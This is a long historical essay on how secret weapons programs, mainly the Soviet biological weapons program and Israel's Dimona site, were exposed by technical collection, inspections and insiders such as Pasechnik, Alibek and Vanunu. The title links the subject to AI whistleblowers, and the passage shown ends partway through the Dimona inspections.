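# Defectors and insiders who exposed secret weapons programs, and what their record implies for whistleblowers at AI developers

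## How does the outside world find a secret weapons program?

A concealed weapons program is one whose existence, scale or purpose a government hides from those who have a right to know about it or would probably object. Several such programs became known in detail because insiders who had worked in them or run them talked. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad research institute, and Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the organization that ran it, told British and American officials about Soviet biological weapons. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan in 1995 and talked to UN inspectors.

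In every one of these cases, somebody outside already knew or suspected some of the truth before the insider spoke. The usual account, that insiders revealed what inspectors and intelligence agencies had missed, is therefore only partly right, and it takes some work to establish how much each insider added. The answer also bears on the newer question of how far the law should protect staff at AI companies who report dangers that outsiders cannot observe.

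The outside world learns of secret weapons programs from insiders, but also from technical collection (satellites, intercepted signals, samples and sensors), trade records, accidents, inspections, and admissions by the programs' owners.

### The view from above

Companies use fermenters, tanks in which microbes multiply in a nutrient broth, to make vaccines, dairy products, alcohol and biofuel. A plant that grows anthrax for bombs uses them too, and in satellite images all of these plants appear as roofs, roads and parked trucks. Amy Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025) gives the example of Stepnogorsk in Soviet Kazakhstan, where one building held ten four-story fermenters and could produce 300 metric tons of anthrax in ten months. An analyst could pick out the bunkers on the site, but could not tell from the outside of the building that it held a factory.

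Inspecting a plant from the inside helps less than one might think. The US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) found that almost everything needed to make germ weapons also has a civilian use, so it can be extremely hard to tell illicit production from vaccine production. At Al Hakam, an Iraqi plant that made a biological pesticide in the 1990s, the chief technician claimed that the line could switch to anthrax within a week. The tank would be the same in either case, but its contents would have a different purpose, and at least some of the people who work in a plant know what that purpose is.

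Nuclear programs are easier to spot, at least while they are producing material. The US National Academies' 2005 report *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* estimates what a state could hide. A reactor that makes plutonium for about ten bombs a year gives off some 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, which infrared sensors on satellites would detect. A centrifuge plant that enriches uranium for the same number of bombs is harder to find. It needs about 10,000 square meters of floor and 300 kilowatts of power, as many large commercial buildings do. Finished weapons are harder still to find, because a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of them and their radiation is detectable only within 100 meters or so.

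Air sampling could fill part of the gap. Extracting plutonium from spent fuel releases krypton-85, a gas that a sampler could detect more than 100 kilometers downwind in stable weather. However, *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, a 2016 review, found that nobody had yet deployed a robust system for detecting nuclear programs from environmental traces, partly because of the cost and partly because simple countermeasures can defeat the sensors. Cameras have improved a great deal. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York, several commercial providers can now take images at a resolution of 25 centimeters or better, sharp enough to see people. Such images still do little to reveal a fermenter inside a building.

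Analysts can miss a weapons site even in a clear photograph because they look for what they have seen before. Aerial photographs from 1957 showed a guarded military installation on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, and captured German files had already suggested that the island was a germ weapons test site. A 1965 US intelligence report still did not conclude that it was one, partly because its test grids looked small and ill-defined compared with American ones. The Soviet military did test anthrax, plague and smallpox on animals there in the open air.

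The 1991 Gulf War was an unusually direct test of technical collection, because American and allied planners had to turn their beliefs about Iraq's germ weapons into a list of buildings to bomb. They looked for fences, guard towers, air defenses and heavy air-handling equipment. Smithson recounts that they had a basically accurate picture of two sites, and that they bombed a baby-milk factory that had nothing to do with the program. Al Hakam, then Iraq's dedicated production plant, was untouched even though it stood alone in the desert and was heavily guarded.

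### Purchases, accidents and admissions

Trade records show what a buyer ordered and who shipped it. In 1988 Iraq bought about 40 tons of growth media, the nutrient that microbes feed on, from the British company Oxoid. The buyer on paper was the Ministry of Health, which had ordinary uses for growth media but not for 40 tons of it. Investigators can use a record like this to decide what to ask about, but it does not prove what the goods were for, and a determined government can stop leaving such records. Unable to buy large fermenters abroad, Iraq equipped Al Hakam with machinery from a veterinary vaccine plant and a protein plant it already had. When growth media became hard to import, Iraqi scientists learned to make their own.

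Accidents can also expose a secret weapons program, but they are harder to plan around. In April 1979 staff at a military compound in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk failed to replace a ventilation filter, and dried anthrax escaped, killing dozens of people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. By March 1980 the US Defense Intelligence Agency had correctly concluded from four Soviet informants that the anthrax had been airborne. The most important informant was a doctor who had compared notes with colleagues and found symptoms that did not fit infected food. The agency was much less sure how much had escaped. In 1986 it estimated 10 kilograms, while Smithson gives about 100 grams. An accident can prove that a site holds something dangerous, but the owner gets to explain it first, and outsiders learn little about how much is there or why.

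Sometimes the government that ran the program discloses it. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. His government gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, a full history of the program and a list of the people in it, and let inspectors visit any relevant site. The inspectors recalculated the enrichment plant's output for every day it ran and balanced the uranium account to within 25 kilograms, which the IAEA considers enough for a first bomb. So even with a small program, a cooperative government and surviving records, there was still room for doubt about roughly one weapon. The government also chose when to disclose the program, and did so more than two years after it began dismantling the weapons in July 1990.

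### Inspectors

An inspection is a visit by outsiders under an agreed right of access, usually with limits on where they can go and what they can test. Inspectors who get into the right building can learn a great deal. IAEA staff wipe filter paper along walls and inside tanks, then measure the particles that stick to it. They found plutonium this way in North Korea's reprocessing plant and highly enriched uranium at an Iranian centrifuge plant. The National Academies judged it highly likely that such sampling would expose any significant secret enrichment or reprocessing at a site under suspicion.

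But somebody first has to suspect the site. For decades the IAEA concentrated on material that states declared. According to *Possible Applications of Commercial Satellite Imagery for International Safeguards*, the agency's efforts to find undeclared work grew out of the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program in the early 1990s.

Inspectors also make the other channels work better. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched Iraq for banned weapons after 1991, received photographs from American U-2 aircraft. At first, the American photo interpreters objected when the inspectors' findings on the ground contradicted their readings of the photographs. Rolf Ekéus, who headed UNSCOM, had the two groups review the images together, and according to Smithson, the interpretations improved.

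### The people who work there

The National Academies concluded that the surest way to find a hidden stock of weapons is through someone who knows about it. Production is even easier to expose because it takes so many people. South Africa's bomb program employed about 1,000 people over its life and never more than 300 at once. A single leak or defection can expose a program of that size.

The Soviet biological weapons program mostly stayed secret despite having about 65,000 staff. No high-level defector got out until 1989, eighteen years after the decree that launched the modern program. Fear explains part of this, as does compartmentation, the practice of telling each person only what the job requires. Smithson, who interviewed more than a hundred Soviet bioweapons scientists, describes four levels of secrecy. New recruits thought they had taken ordinary research jobs, studying how a particular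 virus or bacterium causes disease. At the second level they heard that the work was a defense against an American program, and they didn't learn that it was offensive until the third. Few ever knew the full scope of the work even in their own institute. A worker running a fermenter might therefore know what was in it but not its purpose, and it took someone of Alibek's rank to describe the whole program.

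Insiders can also be wrong, or lie. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no credible evidence of such laboratories.

### Defectors, whistleblowers, spies and leakers

Insiders differ in whom they tell and why. A defector leaves for another state's protection and tells that state what they know. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Glossary of Intelligence Terms and Definitions* (1989), written for American intelligence officers, says that a defector's value lies in "new or confirmatory" information. A defector who only strengthens an existing suspicion has therefore still done what the receiving agency hoped for.

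A recruited spy stays in their job while secretly working for a foreign intelligence service. The International Spy Museum's *Language of Espionage* calls a government employee who does this instead of defecting an agent-in-place. A whistleblower reports a danger or wrongdoing to an authority, an overseer or the public to have it addressed. A leaker passes confidential material to the press or the public without permission, and the motive may be conscience or a grudge.

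These types overlap. Santa Clara University's *Whistle Blowing in the Public Sector* repeats a list of ways to blow the whistle from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers, and one of them is leaking evidence to the media. Dobson warns in *Rethinking US insider disclosures* that the line between a disclosure in the public interest and one with other motives is not always clear, and that governments have sometimes treated people trying to expose malpractice as security threats.

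The best-known weapons insiders also fit more than one type. Alibek defected and told the CIA what he knew, then published a memoir some years later. Vanunu went to a newspaper, as a leaker does, but said he wanted the public to know, as a whistleblower would. An Israeli court convicted him of treason and espionage. Kamel defected and then spoke to the UN's inspectors, who were the right overseers to tell. But he had himself directed the effort to hide the weapons program, and six months later he returned to Iraq and died soon afterward.

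Which type a person becomes depends partly on their options. A Soviet scientist with a bad conscience had no free press to call and no independent parliament to petition, so they could hardly become a whistleblower at home. The National Academies discuss a proposal to change this, called "societal verification", in which states would pass laws that require people to report banned weapons work to an international commission and guarantee them immunity when they do. Pasechnik, Alibek, Vanunu and Kamel had no such laws to rely on.

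### The rules each country was under

The Soviet Union was a founding member of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons. The treaty opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In the year it signed, the Soviet government set up a secret council to supervise its germ weapons work, and a year later it created Biopreparat, a civilian front organization. The program therefore breached the treaty from the day it took effect. Foreigners had no right to inspect the program because the treaty had no inspection system, and it still has none. UNIDIR (2023), a UN research institute, notes that each member has had to rely on its own resources to judge whether the others comply.

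Israel has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them and has accepted IAEA inspection. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* records that Israel is outside that convention too. Vanunu exposed a secret of great public importance, but not a violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because Israel was not bound by it. A law that protects only people who report illegal acts would therefore cover his case poorly.

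Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had signed the Biological Weapons Convention without ratifying it. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) obliged it to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometers, and any material usable in nuclear weapons. Iraq had fifteen days to declare what it held. UNSCOM could inspect the declared sites and any others it named, while the IAEA handled the nuclear inspections. The ban on imports from Iraq, including oil, would stay until the Council agreed that Iraq had complied. Iraq accepted these terms on 6 April 1991, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. When Kamel defected in August 1995, inspectors had worked in Iraq for more than four years, with powers that no member of the Biological Weapons Convention has over another.

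### Four questions to put to each case

"An insider exposed the program" can mean several different things, and four questions help to separate them.

How much an insider adds depends on whether outsiders had already heard a rumor, made an estimate that half the experts disbelieved, or established that the program existed.

An insider may reveal a fact that no outsider had, such as the name of a site or the purpose of a building, or may only add confidence in something that analysts had already written down.

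An insider's account has to be corroborated by evidence that does not depend on that insider. Popular accounts do not always credit the right source for this confirmation. Smithson lists defectors, Western visits and the later dismantling of sites among the means that confirmed the Soviet program. For Iraq's biological weapons, she names UNSCOM's inspections and no defector.

After a secret weapons program is exposed, governments may close it, hide it better, or do very little, and their choice may depend more on politics than on the quality of the information.

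## What did Pasechnik and Alibek reveal about Soviet biological weapons?

Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek revealed the size and purpose of the Soviet biological weapons program and named sites that outsiders could inspect. Others had already told Western intelligence that the program existed, and British and American analysts had believed it for years. Pasechnik also made the case credible enough for an American president and a British prime minister to raise it with Mikhail Gorbachev. Both men came from Biopreparat, the nominally civilian part of the program, and could say much less about the military part.

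### Biopreparat

The United States gave up its germ weapons in November 1969. According to Leitenberg's (2014) testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own program two years later. The program dated from 1928, but the leadership was now attracted by genetic engineering, which might produce bacteria and viruses better suited to war than any in nature. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives most of the credit for the idea to a biochemist, Yuri Ovchinnikov, and a general, Yefim Smirnov. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Stalin to suppress genetics, and in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology. Scientists who wanted modern laboratories could get them by promising the army better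 weapons.

Much of this work went to Biopreparat, which the government set up in 1973. It was officially a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, but a general ran it, the military budget funded it, and a directorate of the Ministry of Defense assigned its institutes their weapons tasks. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) describes the cover stories, which Soviet officials called "legends". A local official who became curious about an institute would hear that its work was secret because it was defensive research. This was easy to believe because the country did have a real program to defend against dangerous diseases.

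Estimates of Biopreparat's size differ, partly because people count different things. In his first interview, with Urban (1993) in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, Pasechnik said it had 25,000 employees and a budget of 100 million roubles a year in the 1980s. Christopher Davis, a physician on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff who helped to debrief him, said in Frontline's television interview *Dr. Christopher Davis* that the civilian side alone involved about 50 establishments and tens of thousands of people over 25 years. Some of those establishments did legitimate work as a front, and others built machines for the rest. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) gives a figure of 65,000 staff for the whole program, including the military laboratories and the other ministries that took part.

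The Ministry of Defense had its own institutes at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk, and a test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who later inspected Biopreparat's sites, placed the organization "at the periphery" of the program. According to Kelly (2002) in *The Trilateral Agreement*, it made the weapons work look respectable and passed expertise and technology to the military. Pasechnik and Alibek therefore knew a great deal about an organization that was not central to the program.

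### What the West knew before October 1989

The anthrax that escaped at Sverdlovsk in 1979 came from one of the military sites. Within a year, American intelligence had worked out that it was airborne, which was good reason to think that the Soviet army was handling anthrax in quantity. After the leak, the army closed the Sverdlovsk production plant, and the work moved to Stepnogorsk, the factory in Kazakhstan whose fermenters satellites could not see.

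By the mid-1980s, in Kelly's words, the British and Americans had "an impressive catalogue of intelligence information" suggesting that the Soviet Union had begun an offensive program after the treaty took effect in 1975. American officials were open about their suspicions. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, an illustrated booklet from the 1980s, treated Soviet work on disease agents as established and included a picture of the helicopters that could spray them. In May 1989 the State Department instructed the embassy in Moscow by cable to ask for further clarification about the Sverdlovsk facility. In the embassy's reply, *Demarche to Soviets on BWC* (1989), the ambassador asked Washington to resend a missing part of the text. Pasechnik defected five months later.

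Davis told Frontline that British intelligence already had "quite a lot of the bones" but little detail, especially about the weapons themselves. By the mid-to-late 1980s, his staff firmly believed that the Soviet program was substantial and offensive, but they could not prove it.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas rate the intelligence lower. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' review of their book, quotes their verdict that American intelligence on the subject was meager and often dubious in the 1970s, and only "a little less meager" in the 1980s. They relied on declassified reports and acknowledge that an unknown number remain secret. Kelly and Davis had seen more of the secret material, but as government specialists they had some stake in having been right. The two assessments are reasonably consistent if the analysts had many indications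 but very few that would have convinced a doubter.

Davis recalled that academics cast doubt on the allegations and that the intelligence staffs of several Western countries were heavily criticized. The critics had some reason for doubt. The Reagan administration had also accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins for use in Southeast Asia, and the Soviet program never produced them. Someone who had looked into that charge and found it weak might well have discounted the true one about Sverdlovsk.

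Governments had their own reasons for not pressing the matter. *The Elephant in the Room* (Davis, 2014) describes "nuclear blindness" among diplomats, ministers and defense planners between 1972 and 1989. They could hardly imagine a serious threat that was not nuclear, so evidence about biological weapons was not passed far up the hierarchy.

No foreign inspector had ever entered one of the program's sites, because the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to. The insiders made up for the lack of inspections and the limits of technical collection, and they helped analysts who were already right to win an argument.

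### What Pasechnik added

Pasechnik defected in late October 1989. Zilinskas writes that he walked into the British embassy in Paris, asked for asylum and flew to England a few hours later, while Urban says he defected on a business trip to Britain. He had become director of a new institute in Leningrad in 1975, at 38, and spent the next five years struggling to get staff, equipment and a building before the work began in earnest. Nobody told him directly what the institute was for, and he learned its aims from top-secret documents he received as director. He said he found out about the treaty only after he defected.

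Davis remembered his heart sinking as he read a message his boss handed him shortly after Pasechnik arrived. Pasechnik had said that a large part of the Soviet program was strategic, which settled a dispute among the analysts about whether it was tactical or strategic. A tactical weapon is for the battlefield, while a strategic one can decide a whole war, usually by striking the enemy's homeland.

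The choice of diseases supported this account. The agents included plague and smallpox, which both spread from person to person. Contagion is of little use against a regiment, and Pasechnik told Urban that he doubted plague shells would work in battle, since the fighting could be over before anyone fell ill. Used on a city of 100,000 people, he thought, the same weapon would kill about half of them and cause panic across the country. He also described discussions that overhead photographs could not have revealed, in which Biopreparat's council talked about giving such strains to special forces or terrorists for use in undeclared wars, where the attacker could deny responsibility.

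Pasechnik could describe the research in order because he had directed part of it. His institute in Leningrad worked on tularemia, a debilitating and sometimes fatal infection, from 1983 to 1985. It had an explosive chamber and aerosol rooms to find what concentration of germs did the most harm. In 1984 Biopreparat's council ordered intensive work on plague to start the following year. The Leningrad staff used harmless vaccine strains because they were in the middle of a large city, and the dangerous bacteria stayed at Obolensk, south of Moscow. A third institute, at Koltsovo in Siberia, worked on lethal viruses.

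Pasechnik's debriefing established that one Soviet aim was a strain of plague that antibiotics could not treat, but not whether the scientists had made it. Western accounts often call this strain "super plague". Pasechnik was more careful than some of the people who repeated his story, and told Urban that the experiments had not succeeded by the time he left. When Frontline asked Davis whether the strain existed, Davis would say only that the Soviets either had it or were close.

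Kelly thought that Pasechnik, who had run one of the institutes, had his greatest effect on senior policy makers. Earlier intelligence had raised concerns among specialists, and analysts had been making much the same case for years, but it took a credible witness to the nature and scale of the work to get policy makers' attention.

### The protest of May 1990 and the Soviet cover story

Soviet officials knew what information Pasechnik had and began preparing for questions within weeks. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) presents translated memos kept by Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member. They show in unusual detail how a government decided what to do about an insider.

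The first, dated 19 December 1989, records a high-level decision to keep saying that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had natural causes, though it also suggests that the military compound might have been involved. On 5 January the Foreign Ministry circulated a draft resolution to 15 people. It proposed telling the West that the accident was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. Five days later Dmitri Yazov, the defense minister, wrote that there had been no accident and that an exchange would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said about never having had biological weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the passage as "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee staffers, one of them Katayev, complained that Karpov had no right to disclose the subject to the people on his circulation list.

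The American and British ambassadors, Jack Matlock and Rodric Braithwaite, delivered a joint protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990. May is the best-supported date because the Katayev papers include notes of the meeting by Alexander Bessmertnykh, the Soviet official who received the ambassadors, and a letter written the next day. Davis remembered the protest as taking place in April, and Leitenberg's testimony puts it in mid-March.

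Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent that letter to Gorbachev, who had asked for it. Zaikov admitted that the military had developed 12 biological "recipes" by 1985, and the means of using them, but he gave a very selective history and suggested that the Americans were doing the same. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials lied to each other, to their own president and to the world. He considers Gorbachev's role before that day unclear. Leitenberg, however, says Politburo documents prove with absolute certainty that Gorbachev knew of the illegal program while he was denying it to Western leaders. Both may be right, because Gorbachev could have known that the program existed and still received a false account of it from his generals.

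Two days after Zaikov's letter, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze took US Secretary of State James Baker sightseeing at the monastery in Zagorsk, a town near the army's institute for virus weapons. In the car, Baker raised the subject of Soviet biological weapons and handed over a paper on what the Americans knew. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be true but would check. President Bush raised it with Gorbachev at Camp David in June, and Baker supplied another paper in July. Shevardnadze answered at the start of August, "We have no biological weapons." A group of officials had met twice in Zaikov's office to write that answer.

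Alibek, then still a Biopreparat manager, carried one of the written denials to the Foreign Ministry. According to Alibek, Karpov told him that he knew who Alibek was and that nothing in the paper was true.

By Leitenberg's count, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet leadership as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, but did not get it to close the program. He points out that Gorbachev was at his weakest, with the Warsaw Pact dissolving, Soviet cities short of food, and the Baltic republics wanting independence. Western leaders also had other requests for him and did not want to bring him down.

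Some cuts to the program had begun before Pasechnik left, so his defection cannot explain all of the reductions after 1989. The Politburo was discussing the program, under the name "Special Problems", in November 1986. Negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty had raised the prospect of foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and the Politburo's discussions produced a proposal to destroy the stockpiles but keep everything else. Destruction apparently started only in late 1989. According to Zilinskas, Gorbachev also approved a gradual reduction in 1987, which cut funding for Biopreparat's institutes.

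### The visits of January 1991

Under this pressure, Gorbachev offered in 1990 to let American and British experts visit Biopreparat. Negotiations over access, recording, vaccinations and the size of the team took months, which also gave the Soviets time to clean up. The experts arrived in January 1991 and had two weeks to visit four institutes: Pasechnik's own in Leningrad, Obolensk and Chekhov near Moscow, and Koltsovo. The two governments chose these four because Pasechnik had known them well and could give recent detail.

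Davis was on the team. The hosts allowed no video, took any photographs themselves, and used up the visitors' time with speeches. At Obolensk they closed off the plague laboratories and some of the aerosol chambers, claiming quarantine. When the visitors reached a large steel chamber built for explosive tests, the light did not work. A colleague passed Davis a pocket torch, but a Soviet official seized his hand and held it for some minutes. The inner door of the chamber was heavily dented. Davis asked what had caused the dents if nobody had set off explosions inside, and was told that workmen had hammered the door because it fitted badly.

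At Koltsovo, the technical staff admitted working on smallpox. Senior officials then contradicted them, and the tour stopped for about an hour while someone made phone calls. The World Health Organization had trusted the Soviet Union to hold the smallpox virus in Moscow, and nobody could properly explain why it was in Siberia, or why research on related viruses needed a chamber designed for explosive release. In Leningrad, Kelly writes, the hosts passed off test chambers as equipment for agricultural projects and milling machines as salt grinders.

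Milling machines can grind salt, so a visitor without Pasechnik's information might have accepted the answer, or might never have asked. The team knew which rooms to demand to see and what had gone on inside them, so it could learn something even from a bad explanation. The false answers, the dents and the slip about smallpox did not come from Pasechnik, but all were consistent with his account. After all the visits were over, Kelly judged that they had confirmed Pasechnik's accuracy about the sites the teams saw. He also says that they produced no "smoking gun". The evidence came from deduction, so a government could still dispute it.

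Pasechnik's information could not guarantee access to closed Soviet facilities, and the terms of access soon got worse. Gorbachev's invitation had carried no conditions, but by late 1990 Soviet officials wanted return visits. Davis blames the State Department for accepting this reciprocity at the first meeting in London. The United States had no weapons program to show, so every return visit gave the Soviet side a chance to claim it had found one. A Soviet team toured four American sites in December 1991 and saw rotting storage bunkers and derelict filling lines, left over from before 1969. Moscow officially concluded that the Americans had a mothballed capability.

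### Yeltsin's admission

The Soviet Union dissolved that same month. Early in 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, told British leaders that the program had continued under Gorbachev and that he would close it. He acknowledged the program publicly under American pressure and banned the work by decree in April, before Alibek defected. Pasechnik's account and the visits that followed from it contributed to the admission, as Kelly believes, but the change of president probably mattered as much, because Yeltsin had no need to defend his predecessor's denials.

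Yeltsin promised to dismiss the officials who had run the program, but they stayed in their posts. New reports from inside the program reached London and Washington that summer, some about Pasechnik's old institute. In August the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and Lawrence Eagleburger, for the United States, wrote to their Russian counterpart that parts of the offensive program were continuing covertly and without Yeltsin's knowledge. Urban, who obtained the letter, reports that it mentions work toward industrial production of a plague strain resistant to heat, cold and 16 antibiotics. If that was correct, the research Pasechnik had left unfinished had gone much further in three years. The Russian deputy foreign minister told Urban that his ministry did not know what went on in Biopreparat, and asked what it could do when officials there said no.

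Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement in Moscow in September 1992. Russia said it had ended offensive research and dismantled its production lines, and it agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. Leitenberg reads the statement as a promise to open military sites as well. Kelly's summary of the terms does not include that promise, though he says the talks that followed were soon mainly about access to those sites.

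### What Alibek added, and what specialists dispute

Alibek, then named Kanatjan Alibekov, reached the United States in the autumn of 1992. He had been deputy director of Biopreparat and had earlier run one of its largest production plants. Pasechnik knew one research institute thoroughly and several others well, but Alibek could describe how the institutes and factories fitted together, and Kelly found that Alibek had the better overview.

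Alibek also took part in the 1991 visits as a Soviet official, and he confirmed that the hosts had deceived the visiting teams both before and during the visits. The teams had already inferred this from dents and evasions. His account gave the governments a way to check those inferences, as well as what Pasechnik had told them.

Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard*, made him the best-known witness to the program, though specialists dispute some of what he said there and elsewhere. In the book, he writes that the Soviet Union stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox for use against the United States and its allies. He also described preparations to put germ warheads on the SS-18, an intercontinental missile, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that nobody ever completed or tested such a system. Alibek had not mentioned these preparations to his American debriefers.

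The missile matters because it affects which countries the weapons could have been meant for. Leitenberg found that the Soviet military had two ways of delivering germs, spray tanks on medium bombers and bomblets dropped from aircraft. Neither could reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, so without the missile the likely targets would have been Europe and China. Alibek was not alone in believing in the missile. Davis also spoke to Frontline as though the Soviets had succeeded in making it. If they had not, Pasechnik's word "strategic" could still describe an attack on a British city, but the claim that the weapons threatened American cities would be much harder to support.

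In another disputed claim, recounted in NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, Alibek attributed a 1942 outbreak of tularemia in the Red Army near Stalingrad to the Soviet side's own use of the germ against German troops. He was born eight years later, so he could have learned of it only from documents or other people. Later research on the program treats the story as spurious.

Alibek's reports of a "chimera", a virus combining smallpox with genes from another virus, are harder to assess. Russian officials called the idea nonsense. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Leitenberg and Zilinskas confirm that Soviet scientists spent years trying to make viruses of this general kind. But the stockpiles that existed in 1990 held only unmodified strains, so the chimera counts as research, not as a weapon ready for use. Davis put it "right at the edge" of what the program was attempting.

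Alibek was most reliable on what he had managed himself, such as production, the organization of Biopreparat and the deception of visitors. His doubtful claims are about missiles, which belonged to the military, and about events before his time. Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat managers lacked the clearance to learn how the Politburo and the General Staff made their decisions, and that they picked up much of what they knew about the military side from officers they worked or socialized with. A listener in 1992 could not easily have told which of Alibek's statements drew on his own work and which he had heard from others.

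### The sites that stayed closed

The first visit under the joint statement, in November 1992, was a formality. A Russian commission of senior academics was supposed to investigate Pasechnik's former institute while British and American officials observed, but the observers ended up asking the questions while the commission watched. The commission concluded that nothing improper was happening there, and the observers went home deeply frustrated.

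The teams then visited three new sites, Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993 and Omutninsk in January 1994, and returned to Obolensk that January. They had better guidance than in 1991 because satellite images and Alibek's information now supplemented Pasechnik's. At the three new sites they found signs of a weapons program that had continued after 1975, including large-scale production in hardened buildings, aerosol chambers and space for weapon-filling lines. But the agreement allowed visits to only four sites, and Russian officials defined a site by its legal ownership. At Berdsk and Omutninsk, the teams therefore could not enter suspicious buildings next door unless they gave up a visit somewhere else.

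Return visits did more damage to the process. Russian teams asked to see two plants owned by the drug company Pfizer, which was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let them in. Kelly lists the American drug industry's anger among the reasons the United States rejected a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, which left the treaty without one.

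The British, American and Russian governments met in London and Moscow during 1994 to discuss the military sites. Russian negotiators insisted on settling rules and definitions first, and asked for access to American military laboratories overseas. The British and Americans gave a confidential account of their own old programs. The Russians eventually followed with a presentation that fell well short of what the other two governments had expected. The process ended with a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the Americans never answered.

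Workers dismantled equipment at Biopreparat's Obolensk site, and its Berdsk and Omutninsk sites turned to other uses. Kelly was unsure how much the inspections had contributed to these changes and thought a lack of money was partly responsible. American and European aid for converting the civilian sites later gave outsiders regular access to them, and Leitenberg is satisfied that they switched to legitimate work.

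The Ministry of Defense's three laboratories were still closed to outsiders when he testified in 2014. Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought it possible that Russia had kept parts of an offensive program, or that the situation was better than people feared, because no outsider knew what had gone on there since 1992. Russian officials again deny that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive program. No one from the military side came forward as Pasechnik and Alibek did. According to Zilinskas, as of 2016 none of the officers who ran that side had spoken about it except to deny that it existed or that its purpose was offensive.

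## What did Vanunu reveal about Israel's nuclear weapons?

Mordechai Vanunu showed the public how large and advanced Israel's nuclear weapons program was. American intelligence agencies had secretly concluded twelve years before he spoke that Israel had the bomb, and many people in Israel and abroad already believed it. American scientists had visited the site eight times in the 1960s, before he worked there, but never found the underground plant that he later photographed.

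### The plant under Dimona

France secretly agreed in 1957 to help Israel build a nuclear complex near Dimona, a town in the Negev desert. A reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, but nobody can make a bomb from the plutonium until a chemical plant separates it from the uranium and radioactive waste, a step called reprocessing. Israel could plausibly say that a reactor was for research, but it would have struggled to say the same of a large reprocessing plant beside it.

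The reprocessing plant at Dimona was a six-floor underground building. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020), Israel bought it from a French company, Saint-Gobain, in a deal separate from the official agreement between the French and Israeli governments. Construction finished around 1965, and Israel reportedly began producing plutonium the next year.

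The United States found out about Dimona late and almost by chance. Cohen and Burr (2015), who edit declassified documents for the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute, trace the discovery to the summer of 1960, when an American corporate official mentioned the project to diplomats in Tel Aviv. The CIA later admitted in a post-mortem, published in the Archive's *Dimona Revealed*, that some of its analysts could have recognized the signs as early as April 1958.

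On 2 December 1960, a committee of American atomic intelligence specialists correctly reported the most important fact about the project, that it included a "plutonium separation plant". They didn't explain how they knew. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) describes this as the only known American intelligence report to say so unequivocally. But through most of the 1960s, later analysts assumed that Israel had no such plant and would have to make a new decision to build one.

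### Eight visits

Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told Israel's parliament in December 1960 that Dimona was a research reactor. American scientists visited in May 1961 and again in September 1962, but officials in Washington regarded the second visit, which was improvised, as a fiasco. In January 1963 American analysts estimated that the reactor, run at full capacity, could make enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year.

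President Kennedy then demanded two visits a year. His messages, which the National Security Archive (2019) has published in full, were unusually blunt for letters to a friendly government. On 15 June 1963 he warned that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about Dimona. Ben-Gurion resigned before the ambassador could deliver the letter, so Kennedy sent almost the same text to Ben-Gurion's successor, Levi Eshkol. After more than six weeks, Eshkol agreed in principle to regular visits but avoided committing to two a year, and the Americans got one a year from 1964 to 1969.

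Eshkol insisted that the visitors were guests, not inspectors, which limited what they could do. Before the January 1965 visit, the State Department asked for at least two days, full access to the reactor and its operating records, and the right to take independent measurements. Eshkol rejected these terms. The team got ten hours at the site, according to Read's *Memorandum on Dimona Inspection and Nuclear Proliferation in the Near East* (1965).

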